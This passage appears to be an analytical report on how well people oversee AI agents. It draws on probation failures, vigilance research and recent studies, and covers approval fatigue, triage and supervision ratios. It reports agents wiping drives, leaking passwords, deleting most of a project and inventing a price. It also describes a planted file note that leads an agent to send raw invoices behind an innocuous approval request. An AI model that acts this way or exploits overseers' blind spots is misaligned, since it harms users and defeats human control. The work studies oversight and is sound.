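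Results have since improved in places. Webster describes a November 2025 inspection of 56 cases in Kent, Surrey and Sussex, which found that work to keep people safe had improved since the previous inspection, although assessment still met the standard in fewer than half of cases. HM Inspectorate of Probation reports that results improved where leaders paid more attention to protecting the public. The probation service was also cutting workloads at the time, and either change could explain the improvement. If the leaders' attention was responsible, that would be encouraging for any organisation that can't hire more overseers.

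### Signs that nobody put together

Official reviews of the worst probation cases show in more detail how people fail to recognise warning signs. When someone on probation is charged with a crime such as murder or rape, the probation service reviews its own handling of the case. Occasionally a minister asks HM Inspectorate of Probation to do the review instead.

Probation staff rated two men as a medium risk of serious harm before they committed murder, and inspectors later concluded that both ratings should have been high. Damien Bendall murdered Terri Harris and three children in Derbyshire in September 2021, three months after a court gave him a suspended sentence for arson with a curfew at Harris's home. *Report Highlights Structural Failings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Independent serious further offence review of Damien Bendall*. Jordan McSweeney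 murdered Zara Aleena in London in June 2022, nine days after leaving prison. The inspectorate's *Independent serious further offence review of Jordan McSweeney* (2023) covers his case.

| Warning sign | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bendall: a former partner's allegations of abuse | Probation service | The author of the court report didn't take them into account |
| Bendall: police concern about a sexual risk to girls | Police, who had contacted probation | Probation staff didn't properly explore or record it |
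| Bendall: drinking and using cannabis again | Supervising practitioner | The practitioner didn't tell a manager |
| McSweeney: 15 intelligence logs, mainly about weapon-making and drugs | Two prisons | Probation's records made no specific reference to them |
| McSweeney: a restraining order | Probation's case system | Nobody set an alert, and his officer learned of it after the murder |
| McSweeney: advice in 2018 to raise his risk level after any similar offence | Probation service | Later assessments ignored it |

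Most of these signs were in the probation service's own records, so finding the information was less of a problem than having someone read it all and work out what it meant as a whole.

Workload clearly contributed. The manager of the practitioner supervising Bendall had 16 staff, and oversaw up to 30 trainees when covering for colleagues, against a recommended ten. She could not read his case when it was allocated. In McSweeney's case, the manager who assigned cases handled seven to ten a day while also running a team, and told inspectors it was impossible to review all the information on a case the officer already knew. That officer was newly qualified and had never heard of the restraining order.

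Other failures had little to do with workload. Before Bendall's sentencing, nobody spoke to Harris, visited her home or asked the police about domestic abuse. The rules required the police check only when the offence involved domestic abuse, and his was arson. In McSweeney's case, staff found the rules for allocating prisoners so confusing that he had no official probation officer in the community for nearly two months after his sentence. A court officer had also put the restraining order on the system without setting the alert that would have drawn attention to it. The alert would have helped even a very busy officer, though one with more time might have opened the document without it.

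The Bendall review also suggests that a small caseload is not enough to ensure that warning signs are noticed. Bendall's case was one of only ten held by a staff member who had not yet completed basic safeguarding training. This person had time to examine the case but lacked the knowledge to recognise the warning signs, and the manager who might have recognised them was too busy to check.

Several people handled each man's case, but their chances of stopping the failure were far from independent. Managers and practitioners accepted Bendall's rating from the court report without question, so they all started from one person's mistake. If the chances had been independent, at 28% each, three people together would have stopped the failure 63% of the time (1 − 0.72³). A second reviewer of an AI agent's work may also add less protection than such a calculation suggests if they can see that a colleague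 has already approved it.

Warning signs have also been missed in child protection, sometimes after people reported them. *Child Protection in England* (Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, 2022) reviewed the deaths in 2020 of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, aged six, and Star Hobson, aged 16 months. Two months before Arthur died, his grandmother reported bruises on his back. A social worker visited the next day and accepted the family's explanation. Relatives had photographs of the bruises, but the agencies never discussed all the evidence together. Star's relatives and friends repeatedly raised concerns. Social workers gave too much weight to claims that the reports were malicious, and closed her case shortly before her death. The panel found that high turnover and heavy workloads in Bradford's children's services had made good decisions much harder.

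### What reviews of disasters can't show

All these reviews start from a death and work backwards, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a historical conflict and judge how likely various endings had been. Those who knew the real ending judged it more likely than those who didn't know it.

Reviewers also don't see the people who showed the same signs and harmed nobody. Serious further offences involve less than 0.5% of people on probation, according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). There were 770 notifications in 2023–24, from a caseload of roughly 240,000. Suppose a certain sign, such as missing appointments while drinking heavily, was present in 80% of the 770 cases and in 10% of all the others. These percentages are invented, and they make the sign a better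 predictor than it is likely to be. About 616 people with the sign would go on to face such a charge, and about 23,900 wouldn't. A reviewer would find the sign in four out of five serious cases, but only one in 40 people with the sign would be charged with a serious offence.

Russell came close to saying this himself. When reporters asked him whether the failings in the earlier Joseph McCann case had been inevitable, he replied, "If you are supervising 105,000 high-risk people then these things happen", according to The Justice Gap.

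Ordinary inspections partly correct for this, because inspectors choose those cases without waiting for a disaster. In six London areas, they looked at 137 people whom officers had rated as medium risk and concluded that about ten (7%) should have been rated high. The error officers made with McSweeney was therefore fairly uncommon, and most of the other people they underrated presumably did not go on to kill anyone. Other faults in the two reviews were widespread. HM Inspectorate of Probation (2023) notes that its local inspections raise the same concerns about workload, risk assessment and management oversight, so these weaknesses are not just a product of hindsight. But if most cases with these weaknesses end without serious harm, correcting them will prevent fewer deaths than readers of the reviews might hope.

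### Why people overlook what is in front of them

Psychologists can measure misses in a laboratory because they know where every target is. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a clock-like face and to report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

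An overloaded overseer can also be bored. Someone with 30 fairly reliable AI agents can have too much to read and almost no problems to find in it, which is perhaps the worst combination for noticing warning signs.

Even people who are not tired miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool stopped searching each image sooner.

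Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer, and 50 without, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

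If this carries over to AI agents, making agents more reliable will make their overseers worse at catching the remaining failures. It would still be worth doing, because fewer failures would go undetected overall. In the tool experiment, volunteers missed 16% of the targets when 10% of images contained one. At that rate, an overseer with 1,000 runs and 100 failures would miss 16. If only ten runs failed and the miss rate rose to 30%, the overseer would miss three. Undetected failures would fall by a factor of about five, while total failures fell by a factor of ten.

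Researchers disagree about how easily the extra misses that occur when targets are rare can be prevented. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that people had often seen the target but had already pressed "no" out of habit. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed rare targets in a harder search, even with a correction button. Reviewing an agent's work is surely closer to the harder search.

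Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback have worked better. Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, traced missed targets to people demanding more evidence before they said "yes", with no loss in their ability to tell targets from clutter. The practice made people readier to say "yes", and the change lasted into periods when targets were rare. Saying "yes" more readily also produces more false alarms.

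Trust in the machine adds to these problems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments in which people supervised automated systems or took advice from them. People checked the automation too little mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice didn't fix it. Approval fatigue is probably a closely related problem.

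Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent people from following bad automated advice. But training does seem to increase checking when it lets people experience an automated aid's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), participants trained this way later verified more of the aid's recommendations. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it can't show how large the benefit would be at work or how long it would last.

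None of these experiments involved reading an AI agent's log. People can recognize a tool in an X-ray by sight, but an agent's mistake may be one plausible sentence among hundreds, and the reader has to understand the task to spot it. The direction of the effects probably carries over to overseeing agents better than the percentages do.

### Acting too late

Even when someone recognises a warning sign, an overloaded manager may act on it too late, as happened in McSweeney's case. He missed appointments on 17, 20 and 22 June 2022. On the afternoon of 22 June, his officer sent a manager a report recommending his return to prison. The manager was supposed to sign it within 24 hours, but six of her staff were away and she was supervising one absent officer's high-risk cases herself. She told inspectors she had been "an SPO and a PO at the same time", meaning a manager and an officer. She had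 heard about the recall only in passing, and signed it on 24 June. Headquarters cancelled his licence about an hour later, which gave the police the power to arrest him. He killed Aleena in the early hours of 26 June.

According to HM Inspectorate of Probation, the national median time from licence cancellation to return to prison is three days, which allows a rough estimate of the delay's effect.

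| | Time for police to find him |
|---|---|
| What happened | about 1.5 days |
| If the manager had signed on 23 June | about 2.5 days |
| If staff had begun the recall on 20 June and a manager had signed the next day | about 4.5 days |

Signing the recall on time would have improved the chances of an arrest, but probably not to better than even. Acting after the second missed appointment might have raised them above even, although McSweeney had no known address and may have been harder to find than most. The decision on 20 June therefore probably did more harm than the late signature. His officer's own manager was unavailable that day, so she asked another, who knew little about the case, had little time for it, and suggested checking with the police before considering a recall.

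Such managers have often had too many staff. Personnel Today reports that in 2019 inspectors of the National Probation Service found more than half of managers supervising 11 to 20 people, when the limit was meant to be ten. Some 68% said they seldom or never finished their management tasks in a week. In a survey reported in HM Inspectorate of Probation's *The role of the senior probation officer and management oversight in the Probation Service* (2024), only 17% of managers in supervision teams said they had time to oversee cases effectively. Of 1,629 inspected cases that needed a manager's oversight, 72% had received too little oversight or none that was effective.

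The inspectors found that managers mostly waited for officers to bring them a concern. A manager who sees only the cases that officers bring can correct a poor decision about a known danger, but will rarely discover a danger the officer missed. An organisation whose overseers escalate difficult AI decisions to a manager will have the same gap unless the manager also looks at some cases that nobody has escalated.

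Good management oversight tends to go along with better work. Ball, Moore and Buckley (2024) analysed 1,550 probation cases in *Frontline leadership in probation and youth justice*. Where inspectors thought the manager's oversight was effective, they judged that officers had done enough to support other people's safety in 68% of cases, compared with 20% of the other cases. The link remained after the researchers controlled for features of the case and the person on probation. But the same inspector judged both the manager and the officer, and a well-kept file would make both look good. Capable officers may also be better at getting help from their managers.

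HM Inspectorate of Probation compared local units and found no clear relationship between how many staff each manager had and how good the oversight was. Managers also dealt with buildings, health and safety and personnel matters, so a manager with eight staff and a building to maintain might have had less time for cases than one with 12 staff and no other duties. In Wales, by contrast, managers had protected hours and a short team meeting each morning. Inspectors thought decisions there were calmer and more considered, but nobody had yet evaluated whether the change improved supervision.

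### Supervising several operations at once

Few researchers have compared supervision ratios with hard outcomes such as deaths. The clearest example comes from surgery. In American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist often supervises several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist, an assistant or a trainee stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022) used records of 578,815 major operations at 23 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. It grouped patients by the average number of operations their anaesthesiologist was covering, and matched the groups on features of the patients, operations and hospitals.

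| Operations covered at once | Patients who died within 30 days or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

The risk rises by 14% from the top row to the bottom row, or about one extra patient harmed in every 145. If the ratio caused this, it does serious harm across millions of operations. But the study is observational, and matching can't remove differences missing from the records. A hospital might give each anaesthesiologist more operations to oversee on days when it is also short of other staff, and the shortage of other staff could be what harms patients.

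The study also can't show which stage failed. A trained person was watching every patient throughout, so late help, or the anaesthesiologist knowing less about each patient, seems a more likely cause than a lack of monitoring. Most AI agents have no such person watching them, so giving an overseer more agents would also reduce how closely each one is watched. But few mistakes by AI agents become irreversible as quickly as a patient's loss of oxygen.

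Finding a safe ratio by counting disasters requires a large study. A hospital would need about 17,000 operations at each ratio to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.06% to 5.75%. An organisation whose agents fail seriously once in a thousand runs would need far more runs to detect the same proportional increase, and it would have to let the failures happen to count them.

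## How well people oversee AI agents in studies and at work

Most studies of how well people catch AI agents' mistakes give each person one agent, or one request, at a time. Studies of people with several agents have mostly measured other things, such as how many agents people felt able to supervise or how much work they finished. Both can improve while oversight gets worse. For example, a developer might feel comfortable with four agents and finish more work than with two, but miss more of the agents' mistakes.

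### Checking one finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's errors. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person judged eight finished tasks, one at a time, with about five minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. For four tasks, they saw a standard display of the agent's steps and screenshots. For the other four, the display also listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and the agent's assumptions.

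| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, both on correct answers that people had rejected with the standard display. With either display, people missed 46% of the wrong answers. The new display made them faster at catching errors and more confident about the ones they missed. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the study can't rule out a real change in accuracy in either direction.

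The false confidence may have come partly from the green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers had added these by hand based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. A summary like this saves reading, but it repeats any error in the agent's account.

An earlier experiment in the same project, also with 12 people, compared three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so these rates are not directly comparable. When people explained their mistakes, they often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, even though the error was in how it had carried out one of the steps.

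Conditions in the main experiment were fairly favorable to the overseers. They had nothing else to do, half of the answers were wrong, and they could search the web themselves, which many did. Several said they wouldn't put in as much effort in everyday life. But the researchers had chosen questions that nobody could check from a single screenshot. The overseer in the earlier example has 323 minutes a day for reviews. At nearly four minutes per answer, that overseer could check about 85 answers a day and might still miss nearly half of the wrong ones.

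Programmers may be worse at catching faults that an agent introduces deliberately. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted it. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code.

### Approving one request

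An overseer who approves actions in advance has a different problem, because the request may not contain the evidence needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in the agent's files leads it to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request is suspicious.

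Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, one request at a time. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
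| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but the estimate of that effect is also compatible with no benefit. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

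People also take longer to judge better requests. With the short description, they caught 45% of the unsafe requests and spent about 16 seconds on each request they judged. With the last version, they caught 76% but took twice as long, so they could answer only half as many requests in the same time. An organisation that measured its overseers by the number of requests they answered would prefer the short description.

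Even with the best version, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so they had little time to tire of the task. People who use agents all day may see hundreds of requests.

### How approval fatigue develops

A new user of an agent has reason to read its first approval requests carefully, because they don't yet know what the agent tends to do. Nearly all the requests turn out to be harmless, so reading them rarely changes the user's decision. Reading also takes time, and the agent does nothing while it waits. After a while, the user approves familiar-looking requests on sight.

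Careful reading can also seem pointless because an approval request shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Many coding tools also let users turn off requests for a type of command, or for all commands. When the agent tries something destructive, the request either looks like the harmless ones or never appears.

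Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some agents had wiped whole drives or leaked passwords. Another 83 reports described weaknesses that had not yet been shown to cause harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval hadn't given the user enough information. Some reports involved both problems.

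Like the reviews of probation disasters, these reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody files one when an agent runs unsupervised and does its job. People who use automatic approval may also differ in other ways from those who don't. Attentive users would not have prevented all of the damage, since faults in the software meant to restrain the agents contributed to 218 of the reports.

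Strict controls can lead to the same result by annoying people. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletions so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. This figure alone can't show that users were fatigued, though it is often taken as a sign of fatigue. If one request in 50 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98%. To find out whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic would need to know how often they approved harmful ones.

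Users also oversee agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong.

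That seems plausible, and for a competent user it may well be a better use of attention. But users may also interrupt because they changed their mind or noticed that the original instruction was unclear, rather than because they caught an error. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which would need more correction however closely they watched. People who had found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

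Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents ask users for permission less often. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them all at the end, and prompts the user during the run only when the agent requests access to something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, this reduced the number of interactions without lowering the agent's success rate. The tests didn't measure how well people review the changes, and a long list of them at the end of the day could also cause fatigue.

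### Written rules and automated review

Two other ways to reduce approval requests are to let users write rules in advance and to have another model screen the agent's actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both with having the user approve every action. The participants were 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised one simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of emails, calendar entries and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge.

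| | Approve every action | Model screens actions first | User writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they avoided committing to a yes or no. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money, they could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first, or never to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people whose approval was needed for every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test this. People in all three groups reported feeling well in control.

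The screening model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with only three legitimate ones. Users still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Removing most of the harmless requests did not make people more careful with the rest, at least in such a short session. An organisation that uses a model to screen actions for its overseers therefore needs to measure what the overseers do with the cases the model sends them.

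The experiment probably understates how well people protect themselves from real harm. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even when the user might have welcomed it. For example, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Some of the people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between written rules and approving each action was still statistically reliable, but the difference between written rules and automated screening was not.

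### Supervising several agents

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 people run three web tasks at once with an AI agent. The tasks were to add a pizza to an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 31 attempts that finished without technical trouble, 16 produced a wrong result, including ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task. The agent's most common mistake in that task was to estimate a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. It did this six times, and only three of the users noticed, none of whom reached the right answer.

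The study had no group doing one task at a time, so we can't tell how much doing three at once contributed to the failure rate of about half. Participants might have missed the invented ticket price even if they had been overseeing only one task. Some of the trouble did come from dividing their attention. One participant said it was hard to go back to a run after missing an important point.

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers in a Microsoft research organisation who run several coding agents as part of their ordinary work. Running three agents at once was the most common arrangement, reported by eight of them. Participants' maximums ranged from three to eight agents at once, although one person also described handing out small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. All 14 found coordination and monitoring a burden. They sometimes discovered that an agent had been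 waiting for some time for an answer to a question they hadn't seen.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side and shows each agent's status on a shared screen. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small projects for up to 20 minutes each, once with the tool and once without. They chose how many agents to use.

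| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

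The tool raised the number of agents people used by about 40% and their output by 63%. People also reported being much better at noticing when an agent needed something. But the small increases in control and in success at redirecting agents were not statistically significant. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference in how easy the agents' work was to verify, while four found it easier with the tool and three found it easier without it.

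The experiment can't show whether more errors got through. The researchers checked that finished jobs matched real changes in the code, but they neither required participants to review the code nor measured how accurately they could verify it. One participant said they were less inclined to ask follow-up questions and "deeply inspect" the work when using the tool. Two others said that switching between agents by hand, though tedious, had forced them to reconstruct what each agent was doing. A screen that saves people this effort may also leave them less prepared to step in.

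The figure of four agents therefore reflects how many agents people predicted they could comfortably oversee, after 20 minutes of work that didn't include careful checking. A manager who adopted it as a safe ratio would be relying on people's untested judgement of their own oversight, which can't account for errors they didn't notice.

### One scientist and five agents

The most detailed record of one person working with several agents comes from a physics laboratory. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totalling more than 50 active hours, in which one scientist directed five agents in X-ray experiments on tiny crystals. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed work to four specialists. One ran the instrument, one analysed the data, one chose where to measure next and one produced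 reports and charts.

The researchers kept every message and later used AI models to trace who made each error and who first caught it. These are the errors made by agents.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' errors | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Caught by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
| Lead agent's errors | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Caught by the scientist | 12 (23%) | 4 (5%) | 11 (17%) |

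The figures include only errors that somebody caught, so the share of all the specialists' errors that the scientist caught could be much lower. The 74% to 88% that the scientist didn't catch can't all be counted as misses, because the scientist may never have had a chance to see an error that an agent corrected within a minute.

The record is more useful for showing which errors a person can catch that agents miss. In the third session, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent looked up the setting and confirmed it. The scientist then saw on a chart that the actual measurements were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and one of the specialist agents found and fixed the fault in its code. The scientist also noticed when the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure. In both cases, the scientist had a picture of the results and knew what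 they should look like. Reading the agents' messages might not have revealed either problem, because the agents treated their settings as working.

The study had one scientist and five agents in every session, so it can't show how a sixth agent would have changed these numbers. The scientist's share of catches rose in the last session, but the work and the agents' setup had also changed. The tracing is imperfect too. When two models from another company rechecked the chains of events behind the corrections, one confirmed 84% of them and the other 79%.

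### Errors caught as the number of agents grows

None of these studies shows how the number of errors people catch changes with the number of agents they oversee. To measure that, researchers would have to give people different numbers of agents, preferably at random, and know how many errors there were to find.

| | People | Agents per person | Number assigned by researchers at different levels | Errors caught |
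|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, main experiment | 12 | One finished task at a time | No | 54% of wrong answers |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | 12 | Three tasks at once | No | Counted only wrong final results |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 | One request at a time | No | 45% to 76% of unsafe requests |
| Yan | 113 | One | No | 40% to 60% of unrequested actions |
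| Long and colleagues | 16 | About two to three at peak | No, participants chose | Not measured |
| Luthra and colleagues | 1 | Five | No | Known only for errors somebody caught |

Comparing the rows shows little about the effect of the number of agents, because the tasks, the definitions of an error and the help available all differ. This applies, for instance, to comparing the 54% caught when people had one task at a time to the results from three tasks at once. The ParallelPilot experiment comes closest to varying the number of agents, but people ran more agents because they had a better tool. The researchers didn't count missed errors, and even if they had, they couldn't have separated the effect of the extra agents from the effect of the tool.

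In the studies with one agent, people missed between about a quarter and 60% of the problems put in front of them. This suggests that a curve showing the share of problems caught as the number of agents grows would start well below 100%. People would probably not do better with ten agents, unless the agents' failures were easier to spot.

### How developers cope at work

People who use agents every day have found ways to avoid checking everything. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent live, and most reviewed the work afterwards. One insisted on reading and approving every line, at least for software that other people depended on, but many used shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything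 odd. Some trusted the agent when the work involved a programming language or library they didn't know. One gave two agents the same job and felt more confident if they agreed.

Each shortcut saves time by giving the overseer something quicker to inspect than the agent's work, but each can miss errors. Tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, and an agent may have written the tests too. Two agents can agree because they made the same mistake. Deferring to the agent on unfamiliar material is probably the riskiest shortcut, because the overseer knows the least about that material and checks the agent's work on it the least.

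People read too slowly to avoid some such compromise. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Reading everything one agent writes would take 3.5 to 10 times as long as the agent took to write it. Three agents writing without a break would produce 10 to 30 times as much as one person could read in the same time. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

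Companies can also limit how much an agent does before a person checks it. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, studied 20 deployments in depth, and found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Short runs keep each check manageable, but the checks take up the overseer's time. If an agent takes ten steps in two minutes and a person spends two minutes checking each run, that person can keep only about two agents busy, by the fan-out formula given earlier.

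That finding is now a year old, and agents now work alone for longer. Anthropic reported that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These were extreme cases, and the typical stretch lasted less than a minute.

### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless taxi companies seem to have achieved much higher ratios. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The ratio of cars on the road to assistants would be lower, since some of the fleet is always charging or under repair. Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, told CNBC in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

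These figures make sense as staffing for a help desk. If an assistant covers 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time, the assistant is busy 30% of the shift. With 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, this rises to 80%. If better software cut the need for help to 1%, 43 cars would keep an assistant busy only 43% of the time. The company can work out how many assistants it needs from the number of requests and how quickly it has to answer them, as in the earlier queueing model.

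But the assistants don't each monitor 43 cars. A Waymo car contacts an assistant when it meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure. The assistant answers a question or suggests a route, and the car continues to drive itself. There may be nobody watching for the rest of the journey. The ratio reflects how often cars ask for help, not how many cars a person could watch for mistakes.

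The difference matters most when a car's software makes a mistake without flagging any uncertainty. In October 2023, another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software could pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. In this case, it had mistaken the crash for a side impact. More assistants waiting for questions would not have helped, because the mistake did not trigger a question.

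If agents ask for help when they are unsure, an organisation can likewise assign many of them to one person and still have every request answered promptly. The ParallelPilot screen similarly draws attention to agents that have finished, stopped with an error, asked a question or got stuck. An agent that invents a ticket price and carries on gives none of these signals until it finishes, and by then the price is part of a plausible answer. Like the probation managers who saw only the cases their officers brought them, an overseer who only answers requests will rarely find such a failure.

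## Deciding which cases get human attention

When overseers look only at what agents bring to them, the agents in effect decide what a person sees. An organisation can instead use triage to choose which runs people review. One person can then cover more agents, but only because the organisation deliberately leaves some runs unread, and it needs some way to know what those runs contain.

### Harm prevented per minute

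The basic rule is to spend each minute of review where it prevents the most expected harm:

value of a minute = (chance of failure × harm if it fails × chance that a review prevents it) ÷ minutes of review

Suppose one agent has written a product page with a 4% chance of an error that would cost €500. Another is about to make a payment with a 0.2% chance of going to the wrong account, which would cost €50,000. Checking the page takes ten minutes, checking the payment takes five, and the overseer would prevent 60% of either kind of failure. Each minute of checking prevents €1.20 of expected loss on the page and €12 on the payment. The overseer should check the payment first, although it is 20 times less likely to go wrong. If the bank has already sent the money and can't recall it, checking the payment won't prevent any loss.

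Suppose an overseer's agents finish 1,000 runs a day and the overseer has time to review 50. Fifty of the 1,000 runs are high-risk and fail 4% of the time, while the other 950 are low-risk and fail 0.2% of the time. For simplicity, assume all failures do equal harm and all reviews take equally long. On average, the high-risk runs produce 2.0 failures a day (50 × 0.04) and the low-risk runs produce 1.9 (950 × 0.002).

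| How the overseer spends 50 reviews | High-risk failures reached | Low-risk failures reached | Total, out of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random across all runs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| All on the high-risk tier | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 40 on the high-risk tier, 10 at random on the low-risk tier | 1.6 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

Triage reaches ten times as many failures as random review for the same effort. Reviewing only the high-risk tier still leaves 1.9 failures a day in runs that nobody reads. Each low-risk run is very unlikely to fail, but there are 19 times as many of them as high-risk runs.

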